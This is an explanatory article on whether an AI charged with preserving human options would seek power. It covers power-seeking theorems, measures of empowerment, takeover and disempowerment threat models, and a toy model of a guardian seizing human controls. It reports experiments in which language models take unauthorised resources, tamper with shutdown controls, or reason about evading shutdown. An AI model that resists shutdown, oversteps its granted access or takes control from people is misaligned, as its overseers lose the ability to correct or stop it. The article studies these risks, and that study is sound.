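# Would an AI charged with preserving human options seek power for itself?

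## What does it mean to charge an AI with preserving human options?

An option-preservation mandate is an instruction or objective telling an AI to keep a wide range of futures available to humans. A guardian is an AI that acts under such a mandate. The mandate matters most for superintelligence, which the research group Forethought, in *Viatopia* (2026), defines as AI that "far exceeds the capability of the best humans across all domains". Such an AI could carry out almost any plan for humanity, so it would matter a great deal which plan it had.

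People disagree about what future to plan for, and those who felt sure of their plans have a poor record. Forethought points out that past utopias mostly look dystopian to later readers, and expects the same of any utopia designed today. People who don't know their destination may still know how to get into a better position. A teenager with no career in mind can get an education, and lost hikers can climb to higher ground. Forethought therefore lists "preserving optionality" among the conditions that would let a society steer itself well. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says this could mean preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives, delaying decisions about who governs space, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. These are tasks for society at large, and an option-preservation mandate assigns some of them to an AI.

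Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, came close to charging an AI with preserving human options. Yudkowsky complained that other proposals for machine morality fixed a few grand principles and had no emergency exit if the programmers picked the wrong ones. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would instead work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Where humanity's course was unpredictable, it should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". One of the essay's stated aims is "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny." But keeping options open is only one part of the scheme, and the same system could overrule a present decision that people would predictably come to regret.

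Roboticists arrived at a similar idea. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) wanted a general rule for robots that did not depend on a robot understanding words like "harm". They applied the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices", to the person beside the robot. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person can move most freely when the robot blocks the beam, so a robot that maximises the person's options stands in it.

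### Options on a small decision tree

Counting someone's options requires a model of choice. Suppose a town owns a valley, and this year its council will either keep the land or sell it to a mining firm. If it keeps the land, next year it can make the valley a forest, a farm, a lake or a housing estate. If it sells, it will only have a say in whether the firm digs a quarry or opens a landfill.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. A state describes the whole situation at one moment. The valley has nine states: the start, "kept", "sold" and six end states. An action is a move available to the agent in a state, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, for example "keep the land, plant a forest, and if we ever find the land sold, choose the quarry". The council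 has 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 policies but only six endings, because many policies differ only in the actions they name for states the council never enters. A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is by some standard. Discounting shrinks rewards that come later. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a reward of 1 that arrives in two years counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 today.

An option is an outcome that an agent could bring about from its current situation, whether or not it ever does. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whoever holds it. This is close to the definition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". People use the word more loosely in everyday speech. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that one natural reading of power is the ability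 to get what you yourself desire. On that reading, a council that wants only a lake and is sure to get one lacks no power.

The crudest measure of options counts reachable states. The council can reach four end states from "kept" and two from "sold". The count doesn't measure whether the council has any say in which one it gets. If the builder ignores the council's orders and picks a use for the valley at random, all four end states are still reachable from "kept".

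Empowerment repairs this. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. For a state *s*, an action *A* and the state *S′* that follows,

empowerment(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S′*), taking the maximum over all ways of mixing the actions.

The mutual information, I(*A*; *S′*), measures how much someone who sees only the outcome learns about the action behind it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier result that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Two reliably distinguishable outcomes make one bit, and four make two bits. With the random builder, the outcome reveals nothing about the order, so empowerment is zero. If the builder is only careless, confusing forest with farm and lake with housing, the council can still give four orders but can count on only two outcomes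 (something green, or something else), so empowerment is one bit. Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. At the start, the council has one bit over the coming year and log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits, over two years.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that likes to stand where it could jump off a cliff but does not intend to jump. Ji and colleagues compare a hiker who stays on a peak, with every trail still available, to one who walks down a trail. Once the council permanently plants its forest, its empowerment over the valley drops from two bits to zero. People acquire options so that they can choose among them, but a measure that counts only options records the choice as a loss.

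Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at a given goal if it began pursuing that goal from its current state. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) defines it as the best value any policy can achieve for a given reward function. If the forest is worth 1 when the council reaches it and everything else is worth 0, the council's attainable utility for that goal is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 once it has kept the land, and 0 once it has sold. If the goal is "quarry" instead, the last two figures swap.

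Turner, Smith and colleagues measure power by averaging over many goals, because a single goal is not enough to measure it. If each end state has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best of four rewards averages 4/5, the best of two averages 2/3, and a single reward averages 1/2. Their formula also removes the effect of discounting, and it gives exactly these figures for the valley if the end states last forever.

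| The council's position | Reachable end states | Empowerment over one year | Attainable utility for "forest" | Average over random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land kept | 4 | 2 bits | 0.9 | 4/5 |
| Land sold | 2 | 1 bit | 0 | 2/3 |
| Land kept, random builder | 4 | 0 bits | 0.225 | 1/2 |

The averages depend on which goals go into them. If everybody in town wants a quarry, selling leaves the council with more power.

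The measures can also differ sharply on what would help someone. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine an assistant that can connect a person to one of two panels for three turns. The first panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person could want. Flipping one switch or none each turn gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. The second panel lets the person reach any one of four goals. It allows only 13 histories (four goals at three possible times, or no goal at all), about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the useless switches. The same problem arises in the valley example. If the forest is described as a thousand planting patterns instead of one, the council gains almost eight bits, though no one in town would notice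 a difference.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power that counts goals instead of states. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the discounted probability *C* that the person would attain it if they tried. Power is then log₂ of the sum of *C*² over all the goals, where the exponent 2 is their preferred setting. A sure choice among *k* goals gives log₂ *k* bits, as before, so a choice between two certainties is worth one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each between two different goals, is worth zero bits, because each of the four goals has probability 1/2 and 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The AI doesn't have to guess which goal a person holds, but it needs a list of candidate goals and a model of how people behave. Choosing the list requires a judgment about which differences matter. That seems unavoidable,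 because no one can preserve every option, and most options differ only in trivial details such as where dust lies.

### Three wordings of the mandate

"Preserve human options" can mean at least three things, and the valley example shows how much they differ. Suppose the town has kept its land, which still has four possible uses, and a guardian watches over it. A power company plans a dam upstream that would flood the valley and leave the lake as the only possible use.

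Under one wording, the guardian must maximise human options. It stops the dam if it can, then keeps going, because draining the marsh would make room for an airfield and so add a fifth use to the existing four. Each doubling of the number of uses adds one bit to the measure of options, and the mandate sets no stopping point.

Another wording sets a floor, say one bit, or two uses. This guardian lets the company build a smaller dam that leaves room for a lake or a farm, and steps in only against the full-size one. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that is still maximised but works somewhat like a floor. In its simplest setting, a person with *W* bits of power adds 2 to the power −*W* to a sum that the AI acts to keep small. Taking someone from one bit to zero then raises the sum by 1/2, while taking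 someone from ten bits to nine raises it by about 1/1000, so the AI protects a person's last bit far more strongly than their tenth. This also helps settle whose options count, which the phrase "human options" leaves open, since the company's engineers are human too and the dam is one of their options.

The third wording forbids the guardian to reduce human options itself. This is a side constraint, which limits what an agent may do rather than setting an outcome it must promote. A guardian under this rule would never flood a valley, but it would let the company flood one. The rule protects the town only from the guardian, and it gives the guardian no reason to act against the company. The other two wordings do give it such a reason, and a company that knows this might want to switch the guardian off.

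### Four things called power-seeking

For Turner, Smith and colleagues, one action seeks more power than another if it leads to states where the agent has more power. By that standard, an agent that merely preserves itself seeks more power than one that lets itself be destroyed. This definition is useful for proving theorems about which behaviour most goals favour, but it covers a lot of harmless behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cautions against reading too much into those theorems, because agents' tendency to preserve their options does not imply that they will seek enough power to disempower humanity.

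The fear that a guardian would seek power covers four possibilities. It might acquire resources such as money, energy or computers. It might become more capable, through new skills or better predictions. It might control others by deciding what they can and cannot do. And it might entrench itself, making itself hard to remove, replace or redirect.

An agent can do any one of these without the others. A trading program that fills an account the town treasurer can freeze acquires only resources. Resources do not guarantee more power, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, getting them takes time and can provoke responses that cancel out their value. A flood-forecasting system that learns from old river records to see two days further ahead gains capability without a new computer. A guardian that uses its one key to keep dam builders out of a valley controls others,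 but the council can still switch it off. *Conservative Agency* describes a small simulated world that isolates entrenchment. An agent walks around a grid towards a goal square, and the run ends early unless the agent disables an off-switch within the first two steps. Disabling the switch gives the agent time to reach the square and no other advantage.

Outside such toy cases, the four tend to reinforce one another. Money buys computers, and a more capable system is better at avoiding shutdown. They are still worth distinguishing, because capping a guardian's budget doesn't stop it from resisting shutdown.

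Tests on current models define power-seeking in a way that doesn't fit a guardian well. *SysAdmin* (2026) is a benchmark that casts a model as a system administrator who should use only the access the job requires. It treats actions that do not serve the human's goal as power-seeking, and lists resistance to shutdown or oversight among the signs. That line is fairly clear for an administrator, but a guardian that seizes the dam company's machinery may be serving its goal, so the definition may not count the seizure as power-seeking.

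The difficult case is a guardian that has exactly the aim its makers intended, has no separate goal of gaining power, and plans well. Would it still acquire resources, gain capability, control others or entrench itself, beyond anything the humans had granted it, as an instrumental goal (something pursued because it helps with a further aim, not for its own sake)? Does the answer depend on whether its mandate is to maximise human options, to keep them above a floor, or never to reduce them itself?

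## Why does keeping one's own options open amount to seeking power?

The usual reason for expecting a well-meaning machine to seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different aims would find the same means useful. For example, neither a robot that fetches coffee nor a program that proves theorems can finish its job if someone switches it off, and both would work faster with more electricity.

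The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the claim that rational agents converge on subgoals such as self-preservation because these raise the chance of achieving their goals later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called a means convergent if having it would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives a typical list: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the second item, arguing that instrumental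 rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom said much about power. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that later writers treated survival, knowledge and money as forms of power, since each lets an agent do more. On that view, keeping one's options open is almost by definition a way of seeking power, because an agent that avoids closing off outcomes keeps its ability to bring them about. Several computer scientists have tried to prove the more interesting claim that most agents would keep their options open whatever their goals.

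### A fork with one ending on the left and three on the right

The best-known proof comes from Turner and colleagues. A robot at a fork in a corridor illustrates how it works. The left path leads to a switch that turns the robot off for good. The right path leads to a hall with doors to a workshop, a garden and a library, and the robot stays forever in whichever room it enters. Nobody knows what the robot is for, so we draw a reward for each of the four endings independently from the same range, say between 0 and 1. The robot is patient enough that only the ending matters.

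Each ending is then equally likely to have the highest reward, as *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* (2020) explains for environments of this kind. Three of the four endings lie to the right, so the robot turns right three times in four. With 99 rooms on the right, it would turn right 99 times in 100. The robot has no survival instinct, and it turns itself off when the off-switch has the highest reward.

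The result depends on how much weight the robot gives to later states. If it cared only about its next state, it would compare just two states, being switched off and standing in the hall, and would be as likely to choose one as the other.

Turner and colleagues write POWER for the average over random goals that measured the council's position in the valley. For a state *s* and a discount factor γ,

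POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*, γ) is the attainable utility at the present state *s*, a total of discounted rewards, and E takes the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, because a total over an endless future would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

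Once the robot is off, the same reward *r* arrives at every step. The total is *r*/(1 − γ), subtracting the present step leaves *r*γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front reduces this to *r*, which averages 1/2. From the hall, the robot can collect the best of three rewards forever, which averages 3/4. So the hall has more POWER than the switched-off state. (The chance of turning right is also 3/4, but the two figures match only because the rewards are uniform.)

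Turner and colleagues also proved a version that doesn't assume goals are drawn by lottery, which answers the objection that real goals aren't. Take any reward function, for example 10 for the off-switch, 7 for the workshop, 4 for the garden and 0 for the library, and shuffle the four numbers among the endings in every possible way. Of the 24 arrangements, six put the 10 on the off-switch and 18 put it on a room, and the split is the same for any four different numbers. In the proof, whenever the off-switch has the highest reward, swapping its number with the workshop's makes the workshop best instead, so the arrangements that favour going right can't be outnumbered. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many arrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

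The argument also applies to environments with chance events, as long as the larger set of possible futures contains a copy of the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads straight to a single game-over state, while staying alive keeps thousands of endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

However, the action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to more POWER than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the better move for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that farsighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

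### Agents that fall short of optimal

Real AI systems rarely find the best possible policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A fruit has the highest utility in four of the six possible orders, so an agent guided by these utilities will survive under most of them.

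The theorem also applies to many other processes. One that picks an ending at random survives two times in three, whatever its settings. The same counting applies to a satisficer, an agent that accepts any outcome above a set standard. A process that runs into the ghost under every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better finds both a key in the first room and a sword further on. If it stays for the key because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards will send it after the sword.

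A guardian would probably come from a retargetable process, because people value AI systems they can point at many different tasks, and preserving human options is one such task. But the theorem compares the many settings people could have chosen, and a guardian has only the one they did choose. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are no cause for concern when an AI is aligned with human interests. They give the example of a robotic mapmaker whose owners would want it to avoid being deactivated.

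### What counting goals leaves out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to drawing conclusions about real AI from counts of possible goals. Thorstad's example is a passer-by who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the acts' true moral values would make something other than helping the best choice, but that gives us no reason to expect a decent person to hurt her. Similarly, AI designers try to choose good goals, so we learn little about the goal they choose by counting the many they would never choose. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

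Another of Thorstad's objections concerns what counts as a separate option. It replaces the off-switch with a door to Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. But then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and it's no longer clear why having only one shutdown state should make agents avoid shutdown. Alternatively, the defender could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers would have an easy way to make AI harmless.

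I think this objection succeeds against the raw count.

The three rooms in the fork count as three endings only because the example describes them that way, just as describing a forest as a thousand planting patterns inflated the town's options in the valley. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* contains a simpler argument that is less vulnerable to this problem. An agent that stays active can still shut down later, so staying active keeps that ending available and adds others. This argument compares one set of options with a larger set that contains it, and it works however finely anyone divides the states.

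Power may be useful for most goals without agents pursuing it. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2024) separates the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents will pursue it, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* builds on the distinction. Thorstad gives the example of having many goals that money would help with, but still being unwilling to rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Agents may also seek some power without seeking a great deal of it, just as very few of the people who want a salary try to rule the world.

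Gallow found that an agent with random desires leans towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping its options open. But Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts keeping options open would lead an agent to disempower humanity, since disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

People often connect power's usefulness to catastrophe through misalignment, where designers make a mistake and the AI ends up with a goal they didn't intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* replies that small mistakes aren't enough. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to overthrow anyone. An AI would do that only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. The guardian here has exactly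 the aim its makers intended, so any power-seeking would have to be explained by that aim rather than misalignment.

### When more power is better for almost any goal

Tarsney defends part of the convergence claim without counting states. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first, because the larger set is never worse and is better for some goals. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

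Some positions improve an agent's chances of achieving any goal it might have. An agent that maximises expected utility and has any preferences will almost certainly choose such a position, and will take at least a small risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect.

But most real choices involve giving up one ability to gain another, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict all of these choices without information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

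| What the agent wants | Best expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Best expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome (utility 0, all others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one good outcome (utility 1, all others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The wording of a mandate to preserve human options could matter for the same reason. A guardian that must keep those options above a minimum mainly needs to rule out the worst outcomes, while one that must maximise them also has reason to boost the best outcomes, so it may seek different powers.

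An agent's goals matter less to whether it seeks power when it has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such a chance would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a lot to seek power. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less useful for predicting what AIs would do in a world with many powerful actors, where none could hope for such control. A superintelligent AI guarding human options might have a chance at such control, which would make it more worrying.

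### Do trained models pursue instrumental goals?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the prerequisites for dangerous power-seeking into agency, motivation and incentives. The AI must be able to make plans and act on them. It must aim at results in the world that are far enough ahead for power to be useful. And seeking power must look better to it than its other options. A chess program plans well but lacks the motivation, because it has no aims beyond the board. A capable guardian would probably have the agency and the motivation, because its job is to act in the world and protect people's future choices. Whether it would seek power would then depend largely on its incentives.

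Researchers can change a model's incentives and observe how it behaves. They need to write the instructions carefully, because behavior caused by ambiguous instructions can look like a desire to survive. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* describes a dispute in which Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued that conflicting instructions might have caused an apparent case of self-preservation.

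*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven realistic jobs in simulated computer systems. In one job, a team is running out of credits for its cloud services. The model can reduce the services and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Other jobs give the model a chance to tamper with shutdown controls or use an account with more privileges. Each model attempted eight versions of each job three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

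The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Whether the model needed the shortcut mattered most. In the basic version, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, that rose to 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. In two other versions, where the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the job. Telling models that success was critical made no difference.

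These results suggest that incentives affect what models do, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the results don't confirm instrumental convergence. Taking a shortcut to finish one job doesn't show that models with many different goals would all seek the same things. The researchers also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In a small follow-up, giving the Gemini models an approved way to report the obstacle cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. A guardian might likewise be less likely to overstep its authority if it had a legitimate way to report that it couldn't do its job.

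Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied how training changes this kind of behaviour. They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, and had another AI judge whether each answer showed reasoning associated with instrumental goals, such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of answers judged to show it was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 46.1% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, and fell to 11.8% by the end.

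So more training towards a goal didn't steadily produce more instrumental reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers near the peak and 88% at the end. The test also measured what the model wrote, and a model may write about evading shutdown without being disposed to do it. Success on problems with checkable answers doesn't usually depend on having power in the world either, so this kind of training may give a model little reason to seek power.

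### From typical goals to one chosen goal

The theorems concern what most goals would favour and how many options the agent itself has. A mandate to preserve human options is a single goal that people choose deliberately, and it concerns someone else's options. Predicting what an AI with this mandate would do therefore requires looking at what that particular goal rewards.

Suppose the robot at the fork has only one goal, to keep all three rooms open to the people in the building. If they can open the doors without its help, the robot can switch itself off and still meet its goal. If the doors will jam unless the robot maintains them, it has a reason to stay on, and it may have a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off, even someone whose options it is protecting. The number of rooms the robot itself could enter makes no difference in either case.

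Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power does not reduce anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. That stops being true once they want different toppings and refuse to give way. A guardian could also have great power without taking any from humans, if it always deferred to them. But it would then have to defer even when they were about to give up the options it was meant to protect.

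## Does guarding other people's options create the same drive?

A guardian wants options for people, not for itself. There is still a short argument that it would end up gathering power:

1. Human options face threats.
2. A stronger guardian averts more of those threats.
3. Its strength costs humans fewer options than it saves.
4. So a mandate to preserve human options favours a stronger guardian.

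This argument doesn't depend on counting possible goals, so Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems don't affect it. Its strength depends on how the AI's mandate is worded. It is strongest for an AI that must maximise human options and weaker for one that must only keep them above a minimum. It has no force for an AI that must only avoid reducing those options itself.

### Threats to human options, and what strength does about them

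Few people dispute that human options face threats. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) describes several that involve AI: a small group could use it to seize power over everyone else, it could make the world too complex for people to understand or steer, or AI systems could seize power themselves. The argument depends on how large such threats are and how many of them people can't handle alone.

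The premise becomes much stronger if the AI counts people's own decisions as threats. An AI that scored the council's permanent forest as a loss would treat every lasting choice as a threat, so it would always have a reason to gain more power.

Whether strength helps depends on the kind of strength and the kind of threat. Better flood forecasts preserve people's options without taking anything from anyone. More money may not help prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding. Strength is probably most useful against rival AIs, which a weak guardian couldn't stop. But Bales points out that people would probably retaliate against an AI that used force on them, with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled, so an AI might do better to trade with them.

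A stronger guardian is also more dangerous if its makers got its aim slightly wrong. A guardian that has the right aim and knows it has little reason to consider that risk, but the risk matters a great deal to the people deciding whether to build one, because they can't be sure its aim will be right.

### Does the guardian's power have to come from people?

Bales argues that an AI can gain power without people losing any. Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to make someone do what they otherwise wouldn't. One person's power-to can grow along with other people's, as when a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and leaves patients able to do more as well. The usual reasons for expecting an AI to seek power concern power-to, so on their own they don't imply that people lose anything. Even power-over can be harmless. A basketball coach decides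 how the team trains and who plays where, but the players agree to this and benefit from it.

Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose out. In domination, AI has illegitimate power over them. In incapacitation, they can no longer build decent lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes. An AI might bring these about because it wanted human labour, or to stop people from switching it off or building a competitor. It might also take scarce resources.

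Bales argues that an AI would have reason to control people only under conditions that may not hold. An AI much weaker than humanity couldn't control people, and one much stronger would have little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger. The danger would then lie between the two, in a "Goldilocks zone" that may not exist. An AI with an insatiable demand for resources could still take what people need, even if they posed no threat to it. The most radical losses would be likely only if the AI's goals covered long periods and large scales.

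Bales assumes that the AI's goals don't include respect for human flourishing, but a guardian's goals do include something close to it. A guardian has no interest in exploiting people's labor, and it would count widespread hunger as a failure. But its goal is broad in the sense that worries Bales, because it covers everyone's options for as long as there are people. The guardian also has a reason to control people that a selfish AI lacks, because people threaten one another's options. A selfish superintelligence could ignore a dam company that posed no danger to it, but a guardian of the valley couldn't, no matter how capable it became, although greater ability might let it protect the valley by gentler means.

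Disenfranchisement would be the easiest loss for a guardian to overlook. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. A guardian that only adds up what each person can do with their own life might see nothing wrong with this.

### Ten controls and one catastrophe

The lever example, a toy model made up for this reference, quantifies the trade-off between safety and control. Humans hold ten controls over their future, each with two settings. Each control provides one bit, so together they allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 futures. A catastrophe would leave only one future, or zero bits. The guardian can take any number of the controls, and each one it takes makes the catastrophe less likely.

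Suppose the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is 50% without help and rises by 5 percentage points for each control the guardian takes. Suppose also that humans lose whatever it takes. If it takes *k* controls,

expected bits = (10 − *k*) × (0.5 + 0.05*k*).

Taking none gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 bits, and taking five gives 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 bits. Taking none is the best choice because taking even one control loses more than it gains. If the guardian takes one, humans are 5 percentage points more likely to keep each of the other nine, a gain of 0.45 bits, but they give up a control they had a 50% chance of keeping, a loss of 0.5 bits.

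If the guardian's controls obey humans, and so still count as human options, humans lose no options when the guardian takes a control. The guardian should therefore take all ten, which removes the danger and leaves humans with 10 bits.

A worse threat can justify taking controls even when humans lose them. If safety starts at 20% and rises by 16 points per control taken, up to 100%, taking the first control now adds 1.44 bits and removes only 0.2, because humans would probably have lost that control in the catastrophe. The AI does best by taking four, which leaves humans six controls and an 84% chance of keeping them, because taking a fifth would add 0.80 bits and remove 0.84.

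| Controls the guardian takes | Safety starts at 50%, humans lose the controls | Safety starts at 50%, the controls obey humans | Safety starts at 20%, humans lose the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5.00 bits** | 5.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 1 | 4.95 bits | 5.50 bits | 3.24 bits |
| 4 | 4.20 bits | 7.00 bits | **5.04 bits** |
| 5 | 3.75 bits | 7.50 bits | 5.00 bits |
| 10 | 0 bits | **10.00 bits** | 0 bits |

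The last column combines a bigger threat with a more effective guardian, but the bigger threat alone is enough to make taking controls worthwhile. If safety starts at 20% and each control still adds only 5 percentage points, the guardian does best by taking three, which raises the expected total from 2 bits to 2.45.

Whether a guardian's strength protects more of people's options than it takes away depends on how large the threat is, and on whether options that people hold by the guardian's permission count as theirs.

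How many controls the guardian takes also depends on how it counts options. If it counted futures instead of bits, each control it took would halve the total. Even with safety starting at 20% and rising by 16 points per control, it would expect about 206 futures if it took nothing and 185 if it took one control, so it would take none. The objective that Heitzig and Potham designed to protect people's last few bits sounds more cautious, but it can lead the guardian to take more. If humanity counts as one person and safety starts at 50%, a guardian using the simplest setting of that objective would take six controls, even though humans lose all six.

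The model leaves out a lot by assuming that all controls are equally useful, that the guardian knows the odds, and that it never causes a catastrophe itself. If taking controls made the guardian more likely to cause a catastrophe, each control would add less safety and might even reduce it.

### Do options held by permission count?

The measures of power described earlier would usually count options that people can use only by asking the guardian. If a guardian reliably moves a switch whenever someone asks, that person has as much influence over the switch as if they had moved it by hand. A guardian that maximised human empowerment would therefore see no loss in taking all ten controls, as long as it expected to obey people's requests.

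Political philosophers in one long tradition disagree. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) describes an employee whose boss could fire them for speaking out about the government, but lets them say anything they like at election time. Pettit argues that the employee has latitude but not liberty, because they speak only with permission and the boss's will is "ultimately in charge". Freedom in this sense is non-domination, meaning that nobody else has the power to interfere at will in one's choices. The view is called republican after ancient Rome, where the model of an unfree person was the slave. Pettit said in an interview with Persuasion that the Romans illustrated the view with a slave whose master is kindly and gentle.

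The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry adds the example of a slave who learns to read the master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be growing freer, which many people find hard to believe. The republican remedy is to reduce the master's power over the slave, since a kinder master would still be in charge.

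Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," Sparrow writes, and people would be in the same position under an AI that treated them well but could do as it liked with them. Sparrow argues that an AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would be compatible with freedom if they could stop it when they disagreed, as citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. But a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to stop it. People would still not be free if the AI never wanted to harm them, because it could if it wanted to. Its design would have to make wanting to harm them impossible, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a design. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

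On this view, humans lose every control that such an AI takes, even if it would willingly use that control on their behalf. But republicans don't object to someone else holding a control if the owner stays in charge of the holder. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Pettit's earlier work, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, even if she pleads for them sooner. Bob has power over Andrea, but he doesn't dominate her because he must answer to her for how he uses it.

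A guardian could hold its first few controls on loan, as Bob holds the keys, because people could use the remaining controls to take them back. Once it held all ten, people would have no controls left to make it answer to them. The lever example gives each control the same value, but losing the last few may harm people more, because it could also make the loss of the earlier ones permanent.

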